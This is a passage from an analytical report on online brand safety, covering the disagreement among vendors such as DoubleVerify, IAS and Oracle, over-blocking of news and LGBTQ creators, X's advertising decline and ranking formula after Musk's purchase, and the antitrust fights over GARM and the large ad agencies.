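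A classifier also needs categories. American advertising agencies published a set in September 2018. The World Federation of Advertisers founded GARM in June 2019, and in September 2020 GARM published the framework that became the industry's shared vocabulary. Its "floor" described content that no advertiser should fund, in 11 categories from adult content to terrorism. GARM sorted other content on the same subjects into high, medium and low risk, and let each advertiser decide how much risk to accept. GARM later added misinformation to the floor, according to *“AI” brand safety technology*, a 2024 report by Adalytics, a company that investigates online advertising.

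The floor corresponds to brand safety and the tiers above it to brand suitability. A brewer and a toy company should both avoid advertising on a terrorist's video, but only the toy company is likely to mind advertising on a whisky review.

### Who pays and who audits

DoubleVerify and IAS are the best-known specialist firms, and Oracle was another major supplier in the data that Smith and colleagues collected. Advertisers pay DoubleVerify according to how many ads it measures. Publishers also pay for some tools, which show them how the firms rate their pages. DoubleVerify's revenue rose 9% to $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, even though the price per thousand ads fell by 2% (Rijo, 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*). Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, had agreed in August to buy DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion (AdNews, 2026, *Nielsen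 to acquire DoubleVerify in $US2.15 billion deal*).

This way of charging rewards DoubleVerify for measuring more ads. It earns nothing extra if users see less harmful material.

Two industry bodies assess brand-safety companies and their methods. The Trustworthy Accountability Group certifies companies that follow its brand-safety guidelines, and had certified more than 110 when the programme began in 2020. The Media Rating Council accredits measurement methods. In October 2025 it ruled that companies could use the term "brand safety" only for services that analyse the text, images, video and audio on individual pages, which excludes services that judge only a whole site or only the words on a page. Few companies had been accredited for that kind of analysis.

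Auditing of the large platforms is patchy. In March 2026, Zefr became the first outside company accredited for rating individual YouTube videos, according to TechIntelPro, nine years after the boycott over extremist videos. Meta won accreditation for the Facebook and Instagram feeds but left the audits within months, according to EMARKETER's *Meta withdraws from Media Rating Council brand safety audits*.

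Smith and colleagues add that the council's guidelines do not define safe and unsafe content or give examples. A company can therefore pass an audit of its methods while classifying a large share of the web differently from its competitors.

### Three companies rate the news

Smith and colleagues measured that disagreement. Outsiders can't normally see the ratings, but some publishers install the companies' tools on their own pages, where the ratings pass through the reader's browser. The researchers collected advertising data from 4,352 articles on 51 popular news domains, and 3,219 had ratings.

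Of the 3,219 articles, 1,416 (43.99%) had been rated unsafe by at least one company. The share was 52.14% on general news sites and 32.67% on sites about a single subject, such as business.

| Company | Articles with ratings | Safety categories | Articles rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAS | 1,666 | 29 | 895 (54%) |
| DoubleVerify | 1,261 | 17 | 448 (36%) |
| Oracle | 1,053 | 10 | 234 (22%) |

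The 44% of news articles counted as unsafe did not necessarily lose their ads. IAS usually gives no overall verdict, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if IAS flagged it in any category, even at low risk. Those categories include politics and pop culture, which many advertisers are happy to appear beside. The sample includes only publishers that chose to install the tools.

When exactly two companies had rated an article, they disagreed on whether it was safe in 22.98% of cases (134 of 583). When all three had rated it, at least one disagreed with the others in 41.57% of cases (37 of 89).

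The second figure, 41.57%, is higher than the first, 22.98%, mostly because it compares three companies instead of two. When three companies label an article "safe" or "unsafe" and don't all agree, one differs from the other two, so two of the three possible pairs disagree. A 41.57% rate among three companies therefore equals an average of about 28% per pair, not far above 22.98%. All 89 articles in the three-company comparison also came from a single site, Forbes.

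Simple percentages can also flatter the companies. Suppose two tools each rated 90% of articles safe at random. They would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without reading anything. To correct for this, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between two tools is scored so that random ratings would get about 0 and perfect agreement gets 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, and treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Oracle and DoubleVerify scored 0.53, Oracle and IAS 0.42, and IAS and DoubleVerify 0.19.

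Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since a company with 29 categories will find more to flag than one with ten. But the companies also disagreed within the same category. The hate-speech comparison covered only Oracle and IAS. In 27 of the 31 cases (87%) where at least one flagged an article, the other did not. Alpha, which also counts the many articles that neither flagged, was still only 0.19.

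Some of the errors are odd. IAS rated an article about a software update for Samsung phones as high risk for drugs. Oracle linked a *New Yorker* article about Black identity to crime. DoubleVerify did not flag an article on exploding pagers in Lebanon for death and injury, although the article reported nine dead and 2,750 injured. IAS also contradicted itself across its separate categories for "adult" and "sexual content". Of the 179 articles it flagged in at least one of these categories, it rated 155 safe in the other.

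Smith and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so they measured consistency rather than accuracy. But if two companies disagree about whether an article contains hate speech, at least one is wrong or they mean different things by the term. Either way, an advertiser that asks to avoid hate speech gets different results depending on which company it hires.

A platform that rates its own content also has a conflict of interest, because lenient ratings earn it money. Reddit decided forum by forum where ads could run. Earlier research cited by Smith and colleagues compared those decisions with automated toxicity scores for about 2.8 million posts from 2022. Forums where Reddit allowed ads were somewhat less toxic on average, but it had blocked ads on only 66 of the 100 forums with the most attacks on people's identity.

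Larger Reddit forums were slightly more likely to carry ads, which would fit a preference for revenue over caution. But the correlation was tiny (0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and Reddit might have known its larger forums better.

### Adalytics looks for the ads themselves

Adalytics tested the tools by looking for big brands' ads on pages where they clearly didn't belong. Its August 2024 report began with a multinational whose ad agency, bidding platform and brand-safety supplier had all said its campaigns were 100% brand safe. Adalytics found the company's ads on pages with obscene titles. It then found ads for many other large companies on pages with racial slurs in the title, including one that repeated a slur 5,861 times. Most of these pages were on Fandom, where fans write encyclopedias about games and films.

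Meanwhile, IAS was flagging harmless pages. It rated a CNN article about a new space capsule as high risk for adult content, and one about pumpkin spice lattes as medium risk for alcohol. In ten of the twelve months to March 2024, archived pages show that IAS rated the *Washington Post*'s front page as medium risk for violence on at least one day.

DoubleVerify and IAS both criticized the Adalytics report's methods, according to Digiday's *AI Briefing*. IAS's *An Update for Customers and Partners Following a Recent Adalytics Report* argues that IAS code on a page doesn't show that the company failed to block an ad, because the advertiser might have asked it only to monitor. It adds that much of the code in the screenshots belonged to tools for publishers.

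Not every such ad is necessarily a failure, but that doesn't explain the ratings. AdExchanger reported that IAS had rated the offensive Fandom pages as safe, and anyone could see those ratings in the pages' code. An advertiser that relies on these ratings can't avoid a page that IAS has wrongly approved. The advertiser may not discover the error later, either. If the same company rates the pages and reports how many ads ran on unsafe ones, it will count ads on wrongly approved pages as safe, so a campaign reported as "100% safe" can still have run beside slurs.

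Adalytics did not estimate how often this happens. It used whatever examples it could find and acknowledged that they might represent a small percentage of ads.

In February 2025, another Adalytics investigation found ads beside pornography, and possibly beside images of child sexual abuse, on the image-hosting site imgBB. DoubleVerify said in its *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) that the site accounted for 0.000047% of the ads it measured, or about one in two million, and that nothing in the report showed its clients' ads beside child abuse images. The company classifies a page only once the page carries enough ads, so ads can appear on obscure, unrated pages unless an advertiser blocks all unclassified pages. DoubleVerify blocked imgBB and put similar sites under stricter review.

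Some marketers told Adalytics that they would not accept a single ad beside such material, even though a rate of one in two million would be excellent for most software. The February 2019 withdrawal from YouTube also began over a trivial amount of advertising.

### Does bad company hurt a brand?

Brand safety is worth paying for only if appearing beside offensive material harms the advertiser, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does. Smith and colleagues cite Bellman and colleagues (2018), who found that ads shown before "unsafe" YouTube videos were no less effective. They also cite Lee, Kim and Lim (2021) and Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami (2023), who found that offensive surroundings made ads less effective and damaged the brand's reputation.

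The type of ad may explain part of the difference. Someone who sees an ad before a video has not yet seen anything offensive to connect it with, whereas an ad in a social media feed appears among the posts.

Johnson and colleagues surveyed more than 200 decision-makers at companies that each spent over $10 million a year on advertising. More than 80% were concerned about brand safety, and the group said it would pay nearly 50% extra for a guarantee that ads would appear in safe surroundings. These answers show how worried advertisers are, but people often promise more in a survey than they would actually spend.

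In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Nature, 2024), Ahmad, Sen and colleagues found that companies using automated ad platforms were about ten times as likely to have ads on misinformation sites as companies that didn't use them. Most of the decision-makers they surveyed wanted to keep their companies' ads off such sites but did not know that the ads ran there. In an experiment with gift cards, people who learned that their preferred company advertised on misinformation sites became more likely to choose another company's card.

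The participants reacted to being told that an ad had appeared beside a false story, without having to see it there themselves. This suggests that advertisers have more to fear from a journalist or campaigner who publicises a bad placement than from the few people who see it. It would also explain why companies could advertise on extremist videos without apparent trouble until *The Times* reported on the ads in 2017.

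### A safe rating for a harmful recommendation

A brand-safety rating describes a page or video but not who the recommender shows it to, how often, or what those viewers watched before. This is the main reason better ratings would not by themselves correct a harmful objective.

An accurate classifier would have rated the Brazilian girl's pool video safe, because the harm came from whom YouTube recommended it to. Similarly, a hundred dieting videos might each suit a yoghurt advertiser, but recommending them one after another to a teenager with an eating disorder could be dangerous.

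The usual measure of success, the share of ads that run beside unsafe content, has the same gap. If a platform shows a million ads in a day and 1,000 of them run beside hateful videos, its violation rate is 0.1%. If the platform removes the ads from those videos, the rate falls to zero, and it stays there even if the platform's recommender then doubles the videos' audience.

Judging whether content is safe for brands is different from judging whether it is harmful. In *Beyond Toxic*, Korotkova and Chung (2023) trained language models to recognise toxic comments, then tested them on captions that people had labelled for a brand-safety customer. The F1 score they used runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the problem texts and wrongly flags few others. The best model scored between 0.51 and 0.90 on five sets of toxic comments, but only 0.25 on the brand-safety captions.

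One reason is that brand safety also covers things such as drugs, weapons, spam and debated social issues. But the same model scored only 0.28 when the researchers kept just the safe captions and those labelled for hate speech or obscenity, so differences in how people apply the labels must matter too. The captions came from a single customer and the models were small, so a current system would probably do better. It would still have to learn what advertisers dislike separately from learning to recognise abuse.

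The two aims overlap for terrorist propaganda and child exploitation, which are bad for both brands and people. Refusing to fund such material may reduce its supply. A platform could also use its brand-safety labels in its ranking, as YouTube may have done in Jörg Sprave's case. But an advertiser that withholds a bid changes only which ad appears, which is the lowest of the five levels of change.

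### What over-blocking costs

An advertiser loses very little when a filter wrongly excludes a page, because it has millions of others to choose from. Griffin argues that both advertisers and platforms therefore tolerate excessive caution. The publisher or creator of the excluded page loses the ad revenue.

Keyword blocking especially affects news organisations because they cover wars, crimes and epidemics. Smith and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate by the verification company CHEQ that mistaken or overcautious blocking cost American news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019, when they earned $12 billion from digital advertising. If the estimate is right, better filters would have raised that income by 23%. But CHEQ sold a more sophisticated alternative to keyword lists, so it stood to gain from a high estimate.

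Earlier work by Adalytics also found many news articles labeled unsafe. IAS objected that Adalytics had mistaken other data for advertisers' lists of blocked keywords, and Adalytics added this objection to *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* in 2021. The dispute leaves the lost revenue uncertain, but Smith and colleagues found unsafe ratings on a high share of general news, which suggests that the problem did not end with keyword lists.

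On social media, GARM's framework treated negative or partisan discussion of "debated social issues" as high risk, and default settings often exclude high-risk content. Griffin points out that this category could include much ordinary political argument.

LGBTQ creators face a similar problem even when their videos are not political. Smith and colleagues describe a study by Bishop (2021) of software that helps brands choose influencers. One tool lowered its "family friendly" rating for words such as "queer" and "gay". Griffin reports that some YouTube creators stopped tagging their videos with such words to protect their income, which made the videos harder for interested viewers to find.

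YouTube apologised in 2017 for restricting videos that included a lesbian wedding and a boy coming out to his grandmother, and called the restrictions technical errors. Griffin objects that both examples were chaste family scenes, and argues that YouTube corrected the cases that most resembled conventional family life but kept the rule that sexuality itself is unsafe. The defensible aim of keeping toy ads away from explicit videos of any kind doesn't justify a filter that reacts to the word "gay".

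### Does "suitability" make platforms more alike?

The industry presents suitability as the answer to over-blocking because each advertiser can now choose its own limits. Griffin argues that in practice it makes platforms more alike. Most advertisers will probably keep the default settings. Meta and TikTok modelled their tiers on YouTube's, based them on GARM's categories and used the same supplier, Zefr. Zefr also offered a set of labelled examples as standard training data for other companies' classifiers. A video that falls outside the standard tier on one platform is therefore likely to fall outside it on the others, leaving its creator without a better platform to move to.

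The group that set these standards was also narrow. When Griffin wrote, all nine members of GARM's steering committee were companies or trade associations based in the United States or Britain, though the framework applied worldwide.

The industry's defence is that advertisers choose for themselves. IAS says that suitability depends on each brand's values and goals, and that it offers much more than an on-off switch. The advocacy group Public Knowledge says in *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that under the industry's model contract for ad agencies, the client decides its brand-safety standards in writing. Audiences also differ in what they find suitable. In a study by DoubleVerify and an agency, younger people found ads beside moderately risky sexual content 24% more suitable than older people did, according to LBBOnline.

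Advertisers can change the defaults, but neither Griffin nor the industry gives figures for how many do. The defaults also vary more than a simple version of Griffin's argument would suggest. Meta started advertisers in the middle tier for ads within videos but in the most permissive tier for its other content. The US Federal Trade Commission has since made its own complaint about uniformity, alleging that the largest ad agencies agreed on a common floor and so deprived advertisers of standards tailored to them.

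Smith and colleagues found that, on news sites, companies often reached different verdicts even when they used similar category names. This further complicates the argument, but Griffin was writing mainly about social media, where one supplier's classifier may serve several platforms. Both could be right about their own part of the market.

They disagree more sharply about the remedy. Smith and colleagues want common definitions, public test data, outside audits and a right of appeal, which would help a publisher that can't tell why its articles keep failing. Griffin's analysis implies that common definitions would also make an exclusion harder to escape, because every company would exclude the same article. A right of appeal would help with mistakes, but not with a rule that correctly identifies a subject advertisers would rather avoid. Google's *Brand safety targeting* still lists filters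 based on GARM's categories, although GARM itself no longer exists.

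## X since 2022: advertisers withdraw and face lawsuits

The 2020 boycott slowed Facebook's growth for about a month. X, formerly Twitter, lost more than half of its advertising revenue and had not recovered it by 2026. If advertisers can correct what a recommender system promotes by withdrawing money, the effect should be easiest to find at X.

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and took it private. He had promised looser rules on speech, and within weeks he dismissed about half the staff and began restoring banned accounts. General Motors, Volkswagen, Pfizer and General Mills paused their advertising almost immediately. By late January 2023, about 625 of Twitter's 1,000 largest advertisers had stopped buying ads, according to Pathmatics data reported by CNN. Monthly spending by all 1,000 had fallen from about $127 million to $48 million.

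### Four years of lower revenue

Twitter earned $4.51 billion from ads in 2021, its last full year as a public company, according to *X to report first annual ad revenue growth since Musk's takeover* (Singh, 2025). After that X published no accounts, so the figures for the next two years are estimates. EMARKETER's *Does Trump's election signal a turnaround for advertising on X?* puts ad revenue at $4.14 billion in 2022 and $2.00 billion in 2023. *Elon Musk's X is seeing ad revenue plunge by half* (Wagner, 2023) reports that people who knew the company's numbers gave Bloomberg a higher figure for 2023, about $2.5 billion.

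Official figures for X became public again in 2026 because Musk had merged his companies. His AI company, xAI, took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and then sold shares to the public. Social Media Today reports, citing SpaceX's prospectus, that X sold $1.8 billion of ads in 2025. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* (2026) quotes the prospectus's figure of a $116 million increase over 2024, which implies about $1.7 billion in 2024. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026) takes the latest figures from SpaceX's quarterly report.

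| Period | Ad revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.51 billion | Twitter's accounts |
| 2022 | $4.14 billion | Outside estimate |
| 2023 | $2.0 to $2.5 billion | Outside estimate and insiders |
| 2024 | About $1.7 billion | Calculated from SpaceX's prospectus |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | SpaceX's prospectus |
| First half of 2025 | $870 million | SpaceX's quarterly report |
| First half of 2026 | $710 million | SpaceX's quarterly report |

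In the second quarter of 2026, X earned $367 million from ads, about two-thirds less than the $1.08 billion Twitter earned in the same quarter of 2022.

Protest does not explain all of the decline in X's advertising. Musk cut sales staff in company-wide layoffs, and the whole online ad market was weak in late 2022. SpaceX attributed the fall in early 2026 to a change of advertising software, though Techdirt points out that SpaceX's finance chief credited the same software with a small rise from the first quarter to the second. Nobody has published a breakdown separating companies that objected to X's content from those that found the ads poor value.

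Twitter was also more vulnerable to advertiser boycotts than Facebook. It depended on large brands that advertised to build awareness, and far fewer small businesses bid for the same ad space. When a brand left, the next bid might be much lower, or there might not be one.

### November 2023

On 15 November 2023 Musk endorsed a post that accused Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people. The next day Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press and social media, published screenshots of ads for Apple, IBM and other companies beside posts that praised Hitler and the Nazis. IBM suspended its advertising that day, and Apple, Disney, Comcast, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount and Lionsgate soon did the same.

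X sued Media Matters, arguing that the group had manufactured the placements by following only extremists and large brands, then refreshing the page until an ad appeared beside an extremist post. X said fewer than 50 of the 5.5 billion ads it showed that day had run beside the posts in the article. Even if that is correct, it would not have reassured advertisers much, because they were also objecting to Musk, the platform's owner. An exclusion list can keep an airline's ad away from a Nazi's post, but the airline would still be advertising on Musk's platform.

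Musk responded at a New York Times event two weeks later. He called the withdrawal blackmail and swore at the advertisers, as MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026) recalls. He also said that the boycott might kill the company, so he did think the money mattered.

The November 2023 departures are the best known but probably not the most costly to X. According to Wagner, X was already down to a little more than $600 million a quarter in the first nine months of 2023, from over $1 billion a quarter in 2022. In the first half of 2025 it averaged $435 million. Most of the fall therefore came before Media Matters published anything. The New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that the November departures could cost X up to $75 million by the end of the year, about 3% of what it expected to earn in 2023.

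### Who came back, and why

Some of the companies that left in November 2023 returned within a year but spent far less than before, so a list of returning brands can mislead in the same way as a list of boycotters. Adweek reported, using MediaRadar data, that Comcast, IBM, Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery and Lionsgate together spent less than $3.3 million on X in the first nine months of 2024, down from about $170 million in the same months of 2023.

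More advertisers returned after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024 with Musk's support. Amazon increased its spending early in 2025, and Apple resumed advertising. Neither company had an obvious new reason to think X's content was safer, but Musk had an office in the White House complex, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with him.

X also gave companies a legal reason to return. It sued a group of advertisers in August 2024, and Techdirt reports that X threatened to add others to the case if they did not buy ads. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Verizon had promised to spend at least $10 million after such a warning. Jasmine Enberg, an analyst at eMarketer, suggested that many advertisers saw spending on X as a cost of avoiding legal or financial trouble.

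The increase in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that X had satisfied advertisers' complaints. It was also smaller than forecasters expected. TheWrap's *X Ad Revenue Surges for First Time Since Elon Musk Purchase* (2025) reported a forecast of 16.5% growth to $2.26 billion, but the prospectus figures imply about 7%. Revenue then fell by 18% in the first half of 2026.

### Hate speech while advertisers were leaving

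The most careful measurement of hate speech on X is in *X under Musk's leadership*, which Daniel Hickey and colleagues published in PLOS ONE in 2025. They searched for English-language posts containing racist, homophobic or transphobic slurs, and used software to exclude those that did not seem hateful. The weekly rate of hateful posts was about 50% higher after Musk's purchase than in the months before, and stayed higher until at least May 2023. Likes on hateful posts rose even faster, so users were seeing the extra posts.

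Advertising revenue fell most steeply during these months, but the withdrawal had not brought hate speech back to its earlier level by then. It may have prevented a larger rise, since nobody can observe what would have happened under the same owner if advertisers had stayed. Hickey and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the rise to any particular policy, and part of it began shortly before the sale.

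Their data end six months before the second withdrawal, in November 2023. By then X had stopped giving researchers free access to its data, so outsiders have no equally good series for the later years and little measurement of whether that withdrawal worked.

X made some changes that advertisers wanted. On 18 November 2022, three weeks after taking over, Musk said that hateful posts could stay on the site, but promised to reduce their reach and run no ads on them. In April 2023 X began to label the posts it had restricted, and that July it reported that they reached 81% fewer people than other posts. It also gave advertisers controls over which posts appeared next to their ads, hired outside firms to measure where ads ran, and recruited NBCUniversal's head of advertising, Linda Yaccarino, as chief executive. In July 2024 it announced that it had rejoined GARM.

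Most of this belongs to the lowest level of change, ad placement. The restrictions went further, because they combined demonetisation with demotion in recommendations, as YouTube had done in August 2017. Musk made the promise while large brands were leaving, and it addressed their complaint directly, which suggests that advertisers helped to bring the restrictions about. He also had another reason to restrict posts instead of removing them, because leaving them online fitted his view of free speech better. The 81% figure is X's own and covers only the posts that X restricted, not the hateful posts it missed.

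### What the ranking rewarded

X is unusual in having published parts of its ranking code. The version it released in March 2023 estimated how likely a user was to take each of several actions on a post. It multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. Among the weights were:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
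| "Show less often", block or mute | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or about 0.12. The same user has a 5% chance of liking an insulting political post, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The political post scores 0.025 + 0.27 − 0.037, or about 0.26, and ranks above the photo. If the user were ten times as likely to report the political post, its score would drop to about −0.07 and it would rank below the photo.

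The formula therefore heavily penalized offensive posts, but only in the feeds of people likely to object. People who enjoy abuse of another group rarely report it. Such an objective can keep most users fairly comfortable while still showing hateful posts to the people most receptive to them, and those posts may harm others who never see them.

An experiment from February 2023 is consistent with this. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users with the newest posts from accounts those users followed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked a political out-group, compared with 52% and 38% of those in chronological order. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. The algorithm was therefore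 still favouring angry material several months after hundreds of large advertisers had left, but without a comparable experiment from before the sale, the results can't show whether the problem was getting better or worse.

X's engineers could change the ranking quickly when Musk wanted them to. Also in February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that they had multiplied the scores of his posts by 1,000 after one drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. Technical difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain why the rest of the ranking stayed much the same.

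Musk has at times described a different objective. In January 2025 he said that X was promoting too much negativity, which increased the time people spent on it but not the time they were glad to have spent, and that engineers would adjust the algorithm. He presented this as a benefit to users and did not mention advertisers. In January 2026 X published the code for a newer system, built on the same kind of model as its chatbot, Grok. Like the earlier one, it predicts likes, replies, blocks and reports and combines the predictions in a weighted sum, so the basic structure of the objective was the same after more than three years of lost revenue. X did not publish the weights.

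If anything, the loss gave X a motive to pursue engagement harder. In the passage of the prospectus that Social Media Today quotes, the company planned to increase revenue partly "by increasing engagement across our users". It also planned to attract a wider range of advertisers, especially those that pay for sales and clicks instead of general publicity. Having many such customers would make X more like Facebook and less vulnerable to a future boycott by famous brands.

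### An owner who could refuse

A company that depended on advertisers and was run to make money would have found it hard to hold out for so long. In April 2022, before buying the site, Musk said he did not care about the economics at all. He presented the purchase as a way to protect free speech, so giving in to advertisers would have defeated part of its purpose. An owner who values looser rules for their own sake may keep them even when they cost the company money.

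Musk still faced some financial pressure, because the purchase left the company with about $13 billion of debt and more than $1 billion a year in interest. But he could add money from his own fortune, no outside shareholders could remove him, and he cut costs drastically.

Since the mergers, ads on X have become a small part of a much larger business. SpaceX had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), so X's ads brought in just under 10% of the total. By the second quarter of 2026, their share was below 5%. Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026) reports that SpaceX had $100 billion in cash reserves.

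The prospectus also shows that the SpaceX division that includes Starlink, its satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI division, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion. SpaceX also rents out computing capacity. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month, though either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic pays as much in nine days as X earned from all its advertisers in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, the AI division's revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

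X is valuable to SpaceX for other reasons too. The prospectus calls it a "free speech platform" and a "data engine" for the company's AI models, which use its roughly 350 million posts a day. X keeps those posts and the people who write them when advertisers leave, so advertisers would have more influence if users left with them.

Advertisers could therefore withdraw most of their money from a platform whose owner has aims other than revenue and still fail to get what they wanted. But such an owner could also accept lower revenue for the sake of a safer algorithm.

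### X sues, and GARM closes

Musk also fought the withdrawal in court, with help from politicians who had begun to investigate it. On 10 July 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published *GARM's Harm*, a staff report based on emails and documents from the group and its members. It alleged that GARM had organised boycotts and steered advertising away from conservative media. In one email cited as evidence, the Danish energy company Ørsted told GARM that it had stopped paid advertising on Twitter on the group's recommendation. In another, GARM's head, Rob Rakowitz, noted that Twitter's revenue was 80% below forecast, which the committee read as taking credit for the shortfall.

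The emails show that GARM's staff discussed particular platforms and publishers with members, and that at least some members asked the staff for advice. The emails are weaker evidence that a common decision bound the members. The committee's staff chose which emails to quote, and GARM maintained that its standards were voluntary and that each company decided where to advertise.

On 6 August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers (GARM's parent body) and several of its members. Marketing Edge reports that X blamed them for billions of dollars in lost revenue. X's argument depended on GARM's rules, which it claimed required members to agree in advance to act together (MLex, *X Corp. says advertisers can't dodge US group boycott claims*, 2025). The advertisers replied that X had described "mere possibilities of agreement" (MLex, *Advertisers file replies in support of dismissing X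 Corp.'s US antitrust claims*, 2025).

Two days after X sued, and before any court had ruled, the federation told its members that it was closing GARM. It denied wrongdoing but said the allegations had drained the resources of a very small organisation. Large advertisers lost their main forum for negotiating with platforms because defending it cost too much, whatever the merits of the case.

In October 2024 X dropped Unilever from the suit after the two companies reached an agreement, according to Law360. X later added other defendants, including Nestlé, Lego and Shell.

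### Why the court dismissed the case

On 26 March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle of the federal district court in northern Texas dismissed the suit (Varona, 2026, *X Corp.'s Lack Of Antitrust Injury Dooms Ad Boycott Suit*). The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* gives two grounds for the dismissal: X had not adequately alleged harm to competition, and it had not alleged an antitrust injury.

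The appeal depends on this difference. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If ten companies read the same news story and independently stop advertising on X, they have made no agreement and have not broken that law, however much X loses. If they agree to stop together, X must still show that the agreement harmed competition in some market. As a private plaintiff, X must also show antitrust injury, meaning that its loss came from the harm to competition and not merely from losing customers.

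John Yun, a law professor who supports X's appeal, says the judge held that a group boycott causes its target this kind of injury only if the target's competitors are involved. If Facebook had persuaded advertisers to abandon X, for example, X would have a familiar kind of claim. Most of the ten remaining defendants sell products such as chocolate, toothpaste or petrol. Pinterest, another of the ten, does sell ads, but X sued it as an advertiser.

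Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, calls this rule too narrow because when members of a trade association jointly negotiate better terms with a company they deal with, they harm that company directly. In one precedent he cites, lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful even though the city was the lawyers' customer, not their competitor.

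The precedent fits companies that join forces to get cheaper ads better than companies that want to avoid association with hate speech. X would say that GARM's members did want better terms, since they pressed it to adopt their standards. The advertisers could answer that each of them was free to buy safer ad placements elsewhere. The American Antitrust Institute took neither side, but asked the appeals court to treat whether competition suffered and whether X is the right party to sue as separate questions.

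X hired Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general, to lead the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Musk Taps Former U.S. Solicitor General To Represent X*. In July 2026, before filing its main argument, X settled with the World Federation of Advertisers, which had already won in the lower court. MediaPost's column, which is hostile to Musk, says the federation agreed never to organise such an alliance again. If so, the settlement gave X a limit on advertisers that the judge's ruling had not entitled it to.

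The settlement did not cover the individual companies. In its August brief, X called their conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott", according to Ars Technica's *X wants to keep suing advertisers* (2026). The US Justice Department then sided with X, MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reported. A year earlier, the department had argued in an unrelated case that antitrust law protects competition in the quality of information as well as in price, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Backs RFK Jr.’s Anti-Vaccine Group Case Against News Outlets* (2025). The department's support for X does not bind the court, but it makes an advertiser's legal position look less secure than the dismissal alone would suggest.

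### The orders against advertising agencies

Large companies usually hire agencies to buy their ads, and six groups handle much of the business: WPP, Publicis, Dentsu, Havas, Omnicom and Interpublic (IPG). A standard that all six apply can affect thousands of advertisers who never discussed it.

On 15 April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states filed a complaint against Publicis, Dentsu and WPP's media-buying company. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) accused the largest agencies of collusion that had distorted public debate. It alleged that they agreed on common brand-safety standards when they should have competed by each offering clients its own approach. According to the FTC, this agreement protected the agencies from competition and cost publishers with disfavoured political views their ad income.

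All three agencies settled. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) gives the terms for WPP, whose media business was formerly called GroupM. The order applies to ad buying in the United States.

| Conduct by the agency | Status under the WPP order |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with another agency to restrict business with a publisher over its news or political and social commentary | Prohibited |
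| Using its own exclusion list based on political viewpoint, "misinformation", outside ratings of journalistic standards, or diversity policies | Prohibited |
| Encouraging someone else to make such a list for it | Prohibited |
| Offering one client's list of this kind to another client | Prohibited |
| Using such a list at a client's express direction | Permitted |
| Discussing with a client where that client's money should go | Permitted |
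| Excluding fraudulent content | Permitted |

The order lasts ten years. WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the settlement is not evidence that they were true. For the first five years, WPP must employ a monitor and file annual reports with the government. The reports must state how many times each publisher appears on clients' exclusion lists because of political ideology. Clients can still exclude publishers for that reason.

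The order defines a political viewpoint broadly, to include the publisher's own views, views in the content beside an ad, and views expressed "by any person". An agency that decided by itself to keep all its clients off X because of Musk's political posts would probably break the order. The text does not mention hate speech. An agency might exclude racist abuse as a matter of taste or safety, but a critic might call it an ideological viewpoint, so cautious lawyers may tell agencies to leave such choices to clients.

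The other large agencies are under similar restrictions. Omnicom and Interpublic accepted theirs in September 2025 as a condition of their merger. Havas, the last of the six, later agreed to a similar order, and the FTC announced that the court had approved it. Only one commissioner voted for the Havas complaint and order, and another was recused.

### Collusion or protected choice?

The FTC's case against the agencies fits antitrust law more easily than X's case against advertisers, because the agencies compete with one another for clients. If six competitors agree on what none of them will buy, a client who wants something different can't get it from any of them, and a publisher that fails the common test loses access to much of the market at once. These effects can occur even if each agency sincerely dislikes the content. Such an agreement can also suppress lawful speech, because the agencies'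 idea of misinformation may be wrong or politically one-sided.

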